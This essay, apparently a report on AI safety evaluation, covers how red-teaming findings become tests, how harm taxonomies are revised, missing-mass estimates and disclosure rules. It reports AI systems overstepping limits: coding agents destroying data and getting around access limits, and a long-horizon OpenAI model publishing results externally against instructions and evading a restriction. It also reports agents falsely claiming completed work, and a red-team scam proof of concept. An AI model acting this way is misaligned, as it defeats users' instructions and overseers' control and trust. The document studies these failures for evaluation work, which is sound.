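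The test would also need a way to recognise the failures. The model grader in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* caught 85% of the failures humans had identified and wrongly flagged 1.1% of the acceptable replies. Among 4,300 users, a grader that accurate would probably catch two or three of the affected people and raise about 47 false alarms, so people would have to read every flagged case before reporting a rate.

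These formulas assume that the samples are independent. The company has 1,130 sessions from the teacher's classes, but they come from 54 pupils with one teacher, and children copy one another's habits. For judging whether the problem exists in other schools, the effective sample size is closer to one than to 1,130. The formulas also assume random selection. Prompts that a team has written to provoke a failure can show that the failure is possible, but the share that succeed doesn't measure how often ordinary users run into it. Before launch, when there are no users to sample, a test that finds no failures can put an upper limit on the failure rate only for prompts like the ones tested.

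Many teams use a classifier to find likely cases and read only those. This is a sensible way to collect examples, but it can badly underestimate prevalence. Suppose a classifier flags 10,000 of a product's million users, and reviewers also check 300 of the others and find no cases. Up to 1% of the remaining 990,000 could still be affected, which is 9,900 people, almost as many as the classifier flagged.

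### From exploration to measurement at Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft assigns exploration and routine measurement to different teams. Partner teams run safety benchmarks, which are fixed test sets for comparing models. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that these benchmarks can only measure harms that have already been defined. The red team explores what harms a new ability might make possible, helps define them and builds new probes for them. The concerns it raises can then lead to new benchmarks.

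In one example, as language models became more persuasive, the team wondered whether criminals could use one to run scams without human help. Its testers got a model to accept a scammer's goal and connected it to ordinary speech software so it could talk with a victim. This proof of concept showed that someone could build such a system, but not how many people would fall for it. To measure that, the team would have to define what counts as being persuaded, find out how well a human scammer does on the same task, and devise an ethical way to run the test.

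The team has taken the same process further for chatbots that talk to people in distress. It is working with psychologists, sociologists and doctors to write guidelines that describe realistic scenarios, give examples of acceptable and risky replies, and rank the possible harms by severity. These guidelines cover most of what a grading rule needs. Microsoft's open-source tool PyRIT helps test more cases by generating variations of a prompt and scoring the replies. But Bullwinkel and colleagues found model graders less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine, and used human experts there.

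*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes a more definite procedure. After outside experts have tested a model, staff work out which of the examples fall under an existing policy and whether they break it. If no policy applies, staff decide whether to write one or to change how the model should behave, so the company settles what it wants before anyone builds a test.

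Evaluation teams can then build an automated evaluation from the testers' prompts. Open-ended testing of the image generator DALL-E 3 had exposed gaps in areas such as misleading images and pictures of self-harm. For some of these areas, OpenAI had GPT-4 write more prompts like the testers'. A GPT-4 classifier then checked whether the system refused each forbidden request or rewrote it acceptably before generating an image. OpenAI can run a test like this on later versions quickly and cheaply.

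Prompt variations written by a model tend to resemble the originals, so a thousand of them may test little more than the first fifty. If related models write the prompts and grade the results, they may also miss the same failures. A team can check for this by holding back some of the human testers' prompts and comparing the failure rate on those with the rate on the model-written ones. Ahmad and colleagues add that findings go out of date as models change, and that testers will need more expertise to judge the work of more capable models.

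Both accounts come from the companies themselves, which naturally chose examples that produced results. They show that a team can turn a strange observation into a repeatable test, but not how often teams succeed.

### The part of a harm that a test leaves out

Some people object that this procedure favours harms that are easy to count. By the time a team has a definition, a rule and an acceptable kappa, it may have replaced its original worry with a narrower one. Gupta and colleagues, who want more rigour, acknowledge that some risks are easy to neglect "precisely because they resist clean measurement".

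OpenAI's red-teaming of GPT-4o's voice mode gives the objection some support, because the finding that was easier to measure got a test first. Testers noticed that the model sometimes imitated the user's own voice without being asked. Ahmad and colleagues report that OpenAI used the testers' data to build safeguards and an evaluation that detects any departure from the preset voice. Testers of the same feature also said fond goodbyes to the model, but emotional reliance did not get a routine test until October 2025. The correct voice is easy to specify and a computer can check it in seconds, whereas emotional reliance concerns what happens to a person over months. Severity may also explain part of the difference, because a cloned voice is useful for fraud.

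Gupta and colleagues reply that rigour governs how a team describes its evidence, not whether it may act. This seems right, but it doesn't address the risk that once a test exists, a good score can persuade everyone that the problem has gone. The team can reduce that risk by recording what the test leaves out beside the score, using a second measure that would fail in a different way, and continuing to let people explore without a script. Refusing to measure would probably be worse for the pupils, because the tutoring company already has figures for usage and satisfaction, and every launch review would have to weigh those figures against a worry with no number.

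For example, the company might respond to the teacher by making the tutor require an attempt before each hint. The share of problems attempted could return to its September level within a week. Someone who read the sessions might find that many of the attempts were just the number 7, entered to get a hint.

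## Changing the categories

Suppose the tutoring company's tests confirm the teacher's finding. In September, pupils attempted 71% of problems before asking for help. In November, on topics of similar difficulty, they attempted 52%. In classes randomly given a tutor that asks pupils to try each problem first, the share hardly fell, and those pupils did better on the end-of-term worksheet. (These results are invented too.) The company knows it has a problem, but its taxonomy still has only the original four categories, so nobody will look for the problem in the next release.

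Many confirmed findings need no new category. If a pupil gets shoplifting tips by asking for them in verse, "illegal advice" already covers the failure, and the company only has to add some requests in verse to its thousand test messages. The company should revise the categories when a failure recurs, graders can recognise it, and using the current list would mean mislabelling it, sending it to the wrong team or letting it through.

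### Five kinds of revision

| Revision | When it fits | How to test the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Clarify a definition | Graders disagree about cases the category was always meant to cover | Reword the rule and give graders new cases. Agreement should rise, and clear cases should keep their labels. |
| Widen a category | The new cases differ from the old ones in a detail that changes neither the harm nor the remedy | Ask the team that owns the category whether it would fix both in the same way. |
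| Split a category | One heading holds problems with different causes, owners or trends | Score the parts separately for past releases. If no decision would have changed, leave the category whole. |
| Add a category | No existing definition covers the cases without stretching | Give graders the old list plus the new category. They should pick out the new cases and take few from neighbouring categories. |
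| Change the unit | Each part looks acceptable, but the whole does not | Show graders the parts one at a time, then the whole record, and compare their verdicts. |

For the tutor, rewording a definition won't help because none of the existing ones was meant to cover passivity. Widening "self-harm" fails its test because the people responsible for that category could not fix a teaching problem. Adding a "dependence" category passes its test if graders can apply it. The unit being graded also has to change from a single hint to a pupil's whole term.

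A category's total often hides the reason to split it. Suppose that in one release four of the thousand test messages get harmful replies, all about shoplifting. In the next release three do, one about shoplifting and two about drugs. The total has fallen and both releases pass the threshold of five, but the second release has a new and probably worse problem.

A team can also "clarify" a definition to get rid of an awkward report. In Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations*, Delta does this by redefining "polyhedron" to exclude Alpha's counterexamples. Whoever proposes new wording should list the past cases whose labels would change. If the only one is the report that prompted the change, colleagues have reason to suspect that the wording was chosen to get rid of it.

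### Building a taxonomy in rounds

A team that needs several revisions at once, or is starting from nothing, may want a more formal method. *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems* (Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann, 2013) surveyed 73 papers that proposed taxonomies in computing and business. It classed 24 of the taxonomies as intuitive, meaning the researchers who made them had relied on their own sense of what belonged together.

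They define a taxonomy as a set of dimensions, each with at least two characteristics, such that every object has exactly one characteristic in each dimension. One dimension for the tutoring company might be the shortest record that reveals a problem, with the characteristics "reply", "session" and "term". Their method, slightly condensed, has five steps:

1. Decide who will use the taxonomy and for what. From that, choose a *meta-characteristic*, the broad property from which every later distinction must follow.
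2. Set the conditions for stopping.
3. Choose a direction. Start from cases if you have many but don't understand them well, or from ideas if you know the subject but have few cases.
4. If you start from cases, look for characteristics that tell them apart and group these into dimensions. If you start from ideas, propose dimensions and then look for cases that have each characteristic.
5. Check the stopping conditions. If any is unmet, do another round, in either direction.

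In their example, they began with three uses of a mobile phone: voice calls, messages and television. Calls and television happen in real time but messages need not, and television sends information one way while the other two send it both ways. That gave them two dimensions, timing and direction. They had to continue because that round had created new dimensions and they had many other uses left to examine.

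Nickerson and colleagues give eight objective conditions for when to stop revising a taxonomy. Roughly, someone must have examined every case or a representative sample, every characteristic must have at least one case, the last round must not have added, merged or split anything, and the list must contain no duplicates. They add five conditions that depend on judgement. The taxonomy should be short enough to use, be detailed enough to separate cases that matter, cover all the cases, be open to additions, and help explain the cases as well as describe them.

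A team can meet all the objective conditions and still miss its most important problem, because the categories depend heavily on the meta-characteristic it chooses. If the tutoring company chose "what a reply contains", it could sort thousands of replies without ever considering the pupils' effort. Choosing "how using the tutor changes what a pupil can do" would lead it to consider effort in the first round. Nickerson and colleagues concede that they cannot say in advance what makes a taxonomy useful, except that people use it, which is circular.

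Vidal, Ivaki and Laranjeiro (2026), in *A Failure Mode Taxonomy and Severity Model for Ethereum Smart Contracts*, applied the method outside AI, to failures of smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and that their owners usually can't correct after release. They took 23 failure modes from earlier studies and needed five rounds to organise them. In the third round, they renamed the failures after what an observer would see. "Frozen-Ether" became "Permanent Asset Lock", and "Out-of-Gas" became "Premature Execution Halt". In the fifth, they replaced three overlapping dimensions with a single account of primary, secondary and other impacts.

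They then tested the finished taxonomy against a wider literature search, a catalogue of 94 known vulnerabilities, and incidents reported after their search had ended. This followed the evaluation guidance in *An Update for Taxonomy Designers* (Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues, 2021). They found no new failure modes. That is a good sign, but categories broad enough to fit anything would give the same result, so a team should also ask how often its graders had to stretch a definition.

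### Starting from someone else's list

*Best-fit framework synthesis* is quicker because it starts with an existing list. Researchers choose the published framework that best suits their purpose and code all their evidence against it. They then look for themes in the evidence that does not fit, revise the framework to include them, and code again until the relevant evidence fits.

In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) used this method for a public database based at MIT. By the March 2026 version, they had extracted 1,725 risks from 74 documents that each proposed a classification of AI risks. They built one taxonomy of what the risks are and another of how the risks arise.

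For the first, they started from a 2022 list of six areas of risk from language models. The risks that most often did not fit concerned AI system safety and limitations, security vulnerabilities, and governance failures such as reckless competition between developers. Comparing the old and new lists shows two of the revisions described above. Slattery and colleagues widened the area on leaked information into "privacy and security" and put competition and governance under socioeconomic harm. They also added system safety as a seventh area. The final taxonomy has 24 subdivisions, and the researchers could place 87% of the extracted risks in it. The others were too vague or did not meet their definition of a risk.

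The second taxonomy began as a 2016 account of how AI could become dangerous and took three rounds to develop. It records whether a human or an AI causes the risk, whether the outcome is intended, and whether it occurs before or after release. Coders could also answer "other" to each question. When recording who causes the risk, they chose "other" for 21% of risks, either because the source was unclear or because the risk came from people and AI interacting. The pupils' passivity would probably also be coded "other", since neither the children nor the tutor caused it alone. A residual category that holds a fifth of the cases is an obvious place to look for the next split. Here, a team could separate risks with an unclear source from those that come from interaction.

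The starting list influences the result. Slattery and colleagues call this a "lens" and tried to limit its effect by coding risks as originally worded. One person coded each risk, discussing difficult ones with the team, and nobody has yet tested whether outsiders would classify new risks in the same way. They might not, because some risks fit more than one subdivision. The teacher's report, for example, would fit either "overreliance and unsafe use", which covers dependence on AI, or "loss of human agency and autonomy", which covers people who become "cognitively enfeebled".

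A synthesis of published frameworks also misses any risk that no framework has listed. The typical document covered eight of the 24 subdivisions, and only 7% of documents covered risks from several AI systems interacting. An evaluation team can apply the same method to its own reports instead. The tutoring company could start with the 24 subdivisions, code the 60 reports it filed under "other" last year, and see which reports fit none of them.

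### Three recent revisions

In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) coded 499 publicly reported incidents from actual use. They started with previously published lists of harms and of engineering failures, and had to change both.

The one new category of harm, "overburdening ecosystems", applied to 26 incidents. It covers the immediate burden on people who have to sort human work from machine output. For example, several magazines received so many poor AI-written stories that their editors stopped taking submissions online. Earlier taxonomies covered the long-term effects of automation on creativity, but not this immediate burden.

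They also split "implementation failures" into three kinds: hallucination (56 incidents), failure to meet the expectations of the setting (36), and failure of common sense (2). A category with two cases looks hard to justify unless those cases need a different remedy.

The biggest change came from incidents in which people had caused harm with a system that may have worked as designed, for instance by making a fake video of a politician. The starting list dealt with engineering, so Li and colleagues added several failure modes related to use. These applied to 301 of the 499 incidents, so the original list would have had no good label for most of the data.

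Public incident reports also cover harms unevenly. Li and colleagues note that sensational cases such as deepfakes are probably overrepresented. Their sources also define an incident as a single event, so harms that build up gradually rarely appear. "Over-reliance" and "addiction" each occur once in the dataset.

In Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, the evidence comes from assistants that write and run code. The two researchers reduced 68,816 papers to 185 relevant ones, and 16,586 problem reports on the software site GitHub to 547 confirmed safety failures during ordinary work. They drafted categories from the papers, then revised them as they read the reports, merging narrow codes such as "infinite loops" and "memory leaks" into "resource exhaustion". They finished with 33 types of risk in seven groups. The reports and the papers were often about different things:

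| Type of failure | GitHub reports | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying data or code without permission | 134 | 0 |
| Getting around access limits | 100 | 0 |
| Losing track of earlier instructions or the state of the work | 89 | 1 |
| Claiming to have done something without evidence | 86 | 0 |
| Leaking passwords or other secrets | 44 | 13 |
| Inventing software packages that don't exist | 1 | 6 |

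A team that took its categories only from the papers would have tested for invented packages and missed most of what users complained about. The gap between the papers and the complaints may partly reflect how Al Hasan and Biswas selected and labelled the papers. They also count no papers on insecure coding practices, yet they say earlier work has examined security flaws extensively, mostly in the context of malicious attacks. Before anyone read the GitHub reports, they used three language models to discard most of them. If those models did not classify an unfamiliar failure as a safety problem, the researchers never saw it.

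Two trained annotators agreed almost perfectly with the lead researcher on small validation sets (kappas of 0.93 and 1.00). This shows that people can learn to apply the categories consistently, but not that other researchers would have come up with the same categories.

*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, sets out explicit rules for revising the categories it uses for failures by *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks by using other software. The developers describe every unsafe run along three fixed dimensions: where the risk came from, how the agent failed, and what harm followed. Each dimension has narrower categories, which the developers change in two ways.

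Evaluation teams add a category when a new setting brings a risk that the existing labels can't express precisely. For OpenClaw, an agent that keeps information between sessions, they added contamination of that stored information. When an inherited category still applies but is too general, they define it more specifically. For the coding agent Codex, for example, they specified that the existing category "failure to check a tool's output" includes unchecked test results and build logs.

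Fixing the top level lets the developers compare the share of failures from each broad source across settings, even when the narrower labels differ. But they assume that the three dimensions will always be enough, and they have no rule for handling a failure that doesn't fit. The developers also used the taxonomy to generate their test cases, so the benchmark can measure how well a model recognises known risks but is unlikely to contain risks missing from the taxonomy.

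### From single actions to whole sequences

Adding labels does not help if graders look at too small a piece of what happened. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model behaved in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured. In one case, it published its results outside the company after its users had told it to share them only internally. Conflicting instructions were part of the cause, because the task itself asked for public submission, but the model also got past a restriction that earlier models had not managed to get past.

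OpenAI's existing controls mostly judged individual actions, blocking forbidden ones and asking the user to approve sensitive ones. In some of the failures, each step looked acceptable but the sequence led to an outcome nobody would have approved. The company paused access and began judging the *trajectory*, the whole sequence of actions in a run. A new monitor checks the trajectory as it develops and can pause the work for the user to review.

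OpenAI also turned failures observed in use into tests, called incident-derived evaluations. It reports that when the model improved on these tests, the model also behaved more safely in actual work. A list of categories would have been a poorer source of tests, because the people who wrote the earlier tests had not anticipated the behaviour. OpenAI also found that its models retained instructions less well over long runs, and that training them to do this better helped.

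Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. It had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. This is encouraging, but OpenAI gives no figures and made the severity judgements itself. It also designed the safeguards in response to these same failures, so the replay is better evidence that they would catch a repeat of the old problem than that they would catch an unfamiliar one. A team can get better evidence by holding back some incidents while it builds the safeguards, then testing on those.

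Larger units have drawbacks. A single action takes seconds to grade, while a run lasting days can take hours to read, so a team can check fewer runs. A monitor that watches for suspicious patterns also interrupts innocent work. OpenAI says the first version of its monitor was deliberately cautious and that it has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions.

Even a whole trajectory is too short to show some harms, including the pupils' growing passivity. For each new category, the team should determine how much of the record a grader must see to detect the failure, and test at that length.

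### Estimating what is still missing

A team that has just revised its list will want to know how much the list still leaves out. It can't count kinds of failure that nobody has seen, but it can estimate the chance that the next finding will be one of them. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) credits the usual method to I. J. Good and Alan Turing, who proposed it in 1953. The team counts the kinds of failure that have turned up exactly once and divides by the total number of findings. If 14 of 200 findings are the only one of their kind, the estimate is:

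14 ÷ 200 = 7%

This works because a finding that is the only one of its kind among the 200 would have looked new if it had arrived last. There are 14 such findings, so the next finding should have about a 14 in 200 chance of looking new if it comes from the same source as the others.

The method estimates the *missing mass*, which *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines as the total probability of everything absent from the sample. It does not estimate how many kinds of failure are missing or how serious they are. A 7% missing mass could consist of one fairly common failure that the team happened to miss or a thousand very rare ones.

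With 200 findings, the estimate is rough. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that holds for any mixture of kinds. With 95% confidence, the error is no larger than

1/*n* + 2.42 × √(ln 80 ÷ *n*)

where *n* is the number of findings. For 200 findings this is about 36 percentage points, so the guarantee cannot rule out a true figure of 43%. For 20,000 findings it is under four points. The formula has to allow for the worst possible mixture, and the actual error will usually be smaller, but a team should not treat 7% as exact.

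The guarantee and the estimate both assume that findings are independent, but testers often copy one another. Suppose a tester posts the 14 unique findings in a shared channel, and colleagues reproduce each of them once. The team now has 214 findings, and none is the only one of its kind. The estimate therefore drops from 7% to zero, and the list looks complete even though nobody has explored anything new. A bounty that rewards one type of attack has a similar effect, because people submit many versions of that attack.

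Copying makes the list look more complete than it is, and careless sorting can make it look less complete. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which uses the same estimate, notes that counting paraphrases as separate items inflates the number of items seen only once. If the teacher's "passive" and the parent's "won't start without it" stay under different headings, the company counts two unique findings instead of one repeated problem. A team could also lower its estimate just by merging categories, so it should decide what counts as the same kind of failure before it starts counting.

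In the data from Li and colleagues, about a dozen harms occur only once among roughly 800 labels, which gives a reassuringly low estimate of about 1.5%. But two labels on one incident are not independent, and journalists often write about whatever other journalists are covering. Even without those problems, the estimate would apply only to the sort of incident that these databases collect, not to gradual harms, which their definition of an incident largely excludes.

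A team can get a more useful estimate by having testers work separately until they have reported, counting copied findings only once, and recalculating whenever the model or its users change. A low estimate warrants special caution when the testers share an office, a briefing and a list of keywords.

### Keeping results comparable

Every revision except a pure clarification changes what the team counts, which can make an old score and a new one impossible to compare. For example, when release 1.5 of the tutor began to require an attempt, a bare number 7 counted as one under the company's first definition of a failure. The company therefore widened the definition to include such entries. Here are the invented failure rates for both releases under both definitions:

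| | Definition 1.0 | Definition 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Tutor release 1.4 | 30% | 41% |
| Tutor release 1.5 | 6% | 33% |

Under the old definition, the company would conclude that it had almost solved the problem. If it switched definitions between releases without rescoring the earlier one, its chart would go from 30% to 33%, and the new release would look slightly worse. Only the second column gives a fair comparison, and it shows a modest improvement.

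To fix this, the team numbers and dates each version of the definition and prints the number beside every score. It also rescores at least one older model under the new version, as OpenAI did when it ran its new mental health tests on a model it had already released. Slattery and colleagues log and date every update to their database, so a researcher can say which version a study used.

The work of rescoring depends on what was revised. If only the definition has changed, graders can relabel saved replies. If the test messages have changed, the team has to run the old model again, which it can't do if it has deleted the model. If the unit being graded has changed, saved replies may be useless if the team didn't save the conversations around them. A team that expects to revise its categories should save complete records and keep old models available for a while after replacing them.

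Changing the unit also makes old thresholds misleading. Suppose graders read 1,000 conversations of 40 replies each and find 200 bad replies, each in a different conversation. Only 0.5% of the replies are bad, which just meets the company's original limit of 0.5%, yet one conversation in five contains a bad reply. The company has to choose a new threshold for conversations, because it cannot derive one from the old limit without knowing how bad replies are spread across conversations.

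### Overlap, growth and retirement

New categories tend to overlap with old ones. Al Hasan and Biswas separate "deception", an unsupported claim to have done something, from "fabrication", which also requires forged evidence such as a fake test log. The distinction is useful because a forged log could fool a careful reviewer. But if the definitions are read literally, every fabrication is also a deception, so graders need to know whether to apply the narrower label or both.

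Teams can give an incident several labels or only one, and either rule can work. Al Hasan and Biswas allow several, which preserves more information but makes the totals add up to more than the number of incidents. The categories in Slattery and colleagues' domain taxonomy also overlap, but their coders choose only the most relevant heading, which keeps the totals simple but hides the second aspect of a case. A sensible compromise for evaluation teams is to allow several labels but name one owner for each finding. Otherwise, a finding about both dependence and teaching quality could wait while two groups each assume the other is handling it.

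Lists also grow because adding a category pleases whoever reported the problem, and people are nervous about removing one. Each category needs test cases, graders and someone to investigate when its test fails. More categories also produce more false alarms. If each category's test has a 2% chance of failing a sound release by chance, and the tests are independent, a list of five categories will wrongly stop about 10% of sound releases. A list of 40 will wrongly stop about 55% (1 − 0.98⁴⁰). Managers who see that many false alarms will start to overrule the tests, even when the failures are real.

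A team can slow this growth by adding new categories on a trial basis. The tutoring company might track "dependence" for two releases without letting it block a launch, provided it sets a date for deciding whether to give the category a threshold, merge it with another or drop it. Without that date, a trial category can easily become another chart that reviewers ignore.

Deciding which categories to retire is harder. One of Nickerson and colleagues' stopping conditions calls for removing any category with no cases. That makes sense when describing existing objects, but a safety category may be empty because the safeguards work, or because nobody is looking for those failures. Vidal and colleagues allowed for a type of security violation that did not appear in any of their failures. A team could similarly move an empty category to a small yearly check instead of deleting it.

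A company can retire a category if the product no longer has the feature that caused the problem, if another category catches the same cases, or if several years of results have never affected a decision. These are better reasons than a lack of recorded failures. When the company does retire a category, it should keep the old definition and scores, record where new reports of that kind should go, and never reuse the name for something else. For example, if the tutor loses its voice feature, the company can stop testing for voice imitation. If the feature returns two years later, the old test will be ready to run on the first day.

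## Rules that oblige a team to consider new risks

The tutoring company revised its categories because a teacher wrote a careful letter and an analyst had two days to spare. If the next such letter arrives in a busier month, nothing obliges anyone to do the same again. A rule can make revision depend less on luck if it settles five things in advance:

1. who decides whether a finding needs a new category, test or owner;
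2. whether that person must give written reasons for saying no;
3. how long the decision may take;
4. where the reporter can appeal;
5. what happens to the next release in the meantime.

For example, the company might require its head of safety to decide within 30 days of a successful replication and to send the reporter the reasons. The reporter could appeal to a board member who doesn't work on the product, and the company could not put out a new release while a decision was overdue.

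Without that last condition, a manager who wants to ship can leave the question undecided. But a company that held back its releases for every complaint would never ship anything, so the invented rule applies only after someone has replicated the failure. If the 60 reports a year that the company files under "other" replicated at the 12% rate used earlier, the head of safety would have about seven decisions to make each year.

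### The Coordinated Flaw Disclosure proposal

Software security has had rules for handling outsiders' reports of vulnerabilities for about 30 years. A researcher who finds a vulnerability tells the company privately and gives it time to respond before telling the public. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, propose a version of these rules for AI. They think AI needs separate rules because a report about a model has to be statistically sound, and because many complaints, such as those about bias, don't fit the security definition of a vulnerability.

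They also worry about what happens when a company rejects a report. In software security, the researcher can publish the details and let others judge. With a complaint about bias, outsiders may be unable to tell whether the reporter chose unrepresentative examples or the company is using statistics nobody else can check to dismiss a valid complaint.

In the first of the proposal's four main parts, the company publishes an extended model card for the whole system, including any filters around the model. The company uses the card to state the system's intent, with measurable targets where possible. For a malware detector, it might promise a false-positive rate of 0.001 for every customer with more than 100 devices. The company also states the scope, mainly by listing known problems that it can't or won't fix within the next year.

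The second part lets the scope expand. A company sets a threshold for "common use", such as a share of users or a number of deployments, and reviews actual use every three or six months. When an unplanned use passes the threshold, the company adds it to the card and accepts reports about it.

The third is an independent panel. The company first checks whether the reporter's examples support the claim, then decides whether the behaviour is in scope and contradicts the stated intent. The reporter can appeal to the panel against any rejection. If the company says the examples are unrepresentative, the panel can ask for the company's internal data, which it need not show to the reporter.

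The panel also handles reports that fall outside the stated intent but seem to involve a common use. It considers how severe and widespread the harm is and consults the company. It can then recommend accepting the flaw, suggest a change to the card, advise on temporary protections, or decide that the public should know about an out-of-scope problem. This last power would help most with unclassified findings, because a company could no longer close a report just by calling it out of scope.

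The fourth part is automatic verification. Software reruns the reporter's examples to confirm the problem. The company keeps the examples to check later versions of the model.

The teacher would still have difficulty with her report. Expanding the scope adds new *uses*, but her pupils are using the tutor as its makers intended, and only the harm is new. Reporters must also submit outputs that the model should not have produced, and what she has is 19 good hints. The panel could help her only if the tutor's card, which the company writes, promised something about learning.

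A company with a very large product should set its threshold for common use as an absolute number of users as well as a percentage. A threshold of 1% alone would leave out the roughly 1.2 million weekly ChatGPT users who, by OpenAI's estimate, show signs of heightened attachment to the chatbot.

The proposal by Cattell and colleagues meets some of the five parts of a binding rule. It is strong on appeals and fairly clear about who decides and on what grounds. But it sets no deadline for the company's answer and gives the panel no power to hold back a release.

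### What the 2024 trial tested

Generative Red Team 2, the DEF CON event described earlier, was a trial of this proposal. The plan Cattell and colleagues published for it included detailed model cards, statistical reports, a submission platform, replies from the developer and independent adjudication. The plan did not list expanding the scope or checking old flaws against new versions, so those parts of the proposal seem to remain untested.

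The legal-advice report came close to testing the common-use idea, but it had the opposite effect because the panel responded by removing a use from OLMo's card. A company can evidently respond to a finding about a common use by no longer endorsing that use.

Appeals at the event went to its organisers, who wanted it to succeed, and the Allen Institute had volunteered to take part. The trial therefore shows that a willing developer can run such a process for two days, but not whether a company would accept a ruling that threatened a profitable launch. Precedents in software security are somewhat encouraging. MITRE, which runs the main catalogue of vulnerabilities, already settles disputes over what belongs in it, and the bounty platforms HackerOne and Bugcrowd offer mediation or appeals.

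### What NIST and the European Union ask for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. In the part called MEASURE, NIST asks organisations to have staff, methods and records for regularly finding and tracking risks, including unanticipated ones. It asks them to consider how to track risks that current techniques can't measure well, and to document any they will not or cannot measure. NIST also asks them to give users and affected communities a way to report problems and appeal against outcomes.

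These provisions apply well to the teacher's report. A company that followed them would at least have to record that it had no measure of pupils' effort. But the framework is voluntary, so NIST can't penalise a company for ignoring it. It also lets each organisation choose its decision-maker and deadlines. A school district could make the provisions binding on the tutoring company by writing them into its contract.

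The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has more legal weight. Developers of the most capable models can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those who sign it must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets specified criteria (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025).

The code's signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the AI. They must also follow a structured process to look for other risks on a comparable scale. Their evaluations must include open-ended testing meant to reveal unexpected behaviour. They must report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

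A developer can decline to sign but must then show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The Act allows these developers to be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its timetable set August 2026 as the date when fines could begin.

The code therefore obliges a company to look for unfamiliar risks, which NIST can only recommend. The company is still the first to judge whether a surprising result is a risk large enough for the code to cover. Pupils' growing passivity would probably not count as a serious incident, because that term covers harms such as deaths and the disruption of critical infrastructure. In addition, the duties would fall on the developer of the tutor's underlying model, who may never hear from the teacher.

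California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. As with model cards, companies have a reason to promise little. A company could break a promise to assess every new risk within 30 days, but probably not a promise only to "consider emerging risks as appropriate".

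### Twelve frameworks and one neglected criterion

Companies may be held to their own frameworks, so the promises in them matter. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored 12 companies' frameworks in an assessment first published in December 2025 and later revised. They used 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance.

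Each criterion receives 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%. A score of 0% means that the company doesn't mention the subject, and 10% that it barely acknowledges it. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher gave the initial scores for three of the areas, and a second gave those for governance. Two others then checked the scores for consistency.

One criterion is whether surprising red-teaming results lead to new *risk modelling*, which means working out step by step how a system could cause harm. The table shows scores for this and two related subjects.

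| Company | Overall | Searching for unknown risks before release | Using red-teaming findings in risk models | Handling new risks after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| G42 | 24% | 7% | 0% | 25% |
| Meta | 21% | 0% | 0% | 63% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Amazon | 18% | 10% | 0% | 5% |
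| xAI | 16% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 7% | 10% | 5% |
| Magic | 11% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 8% | 0% | 0% | 25% |

NVIDIA got its 10% for a passage about "speculative risks", in which the company promises to stress-test its most advanced models against extreme but plausible scenarios, so that "both known and emergent hazards are taken into account". The assessors gave it some credit for recognising that red-teaming can reveal risks that need analysis, but they read the passage as covering only hazards that NVIDIA had already specified and not yet seen in a model. To score higher, NVIDIA would have to test without a fixed list of hazards and commit to new risk modelling whenever the testers found something new.

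The gap between NVIDIA and the other 11 companies therefore amounts to a few sentences, and another assessor might reasonably have given NVIDIA zero. More importantly, no company scored above 10%. The criterion also has little effect on the totals. Multiplying the published weights gives it 0.6% of the overall score and all three subjects in the table about 7% together, so a company could ignore new risks completely and still score about 93%.

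A company that scores zero may still listen to its testers, because Stelling and colleagues gave credit only for practices described in the frameworks. A separate paper by Ahmad and colleagues, for example, describes OpenAI's procedure for writing a new policy when no existing one covers a red-teaming example. The assessors excluded such papers because a paper may describe something a company did once, while a framework commits it to continuing. They also graded the presence of a promise and not its quality, so a detailed but useless procedure could score well.

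The assessors are not entirely detached, either. They disclose that SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates that came third. The criteria come from an earlier proposal that one of the assessors, Siméon Campos, wrote with others, borrowing from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Other reviewers rank the companies differently, but the order matters less here than the near-zero scores for all 12, which bias towards one company would not explain.

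### How a new risk gets onto a developer's list

In an early version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI called its risk categories "almost certainly not exhaustive" and set up a dedicated workstream to identify and add new ones. Stelling and colleagues found no equivalent commitment in the later version they assessed.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a capability counts as a relevant risk only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI also has Research Categories for emerging capabilities. These categories work a little like the trial categories suggested for the tutoring company.

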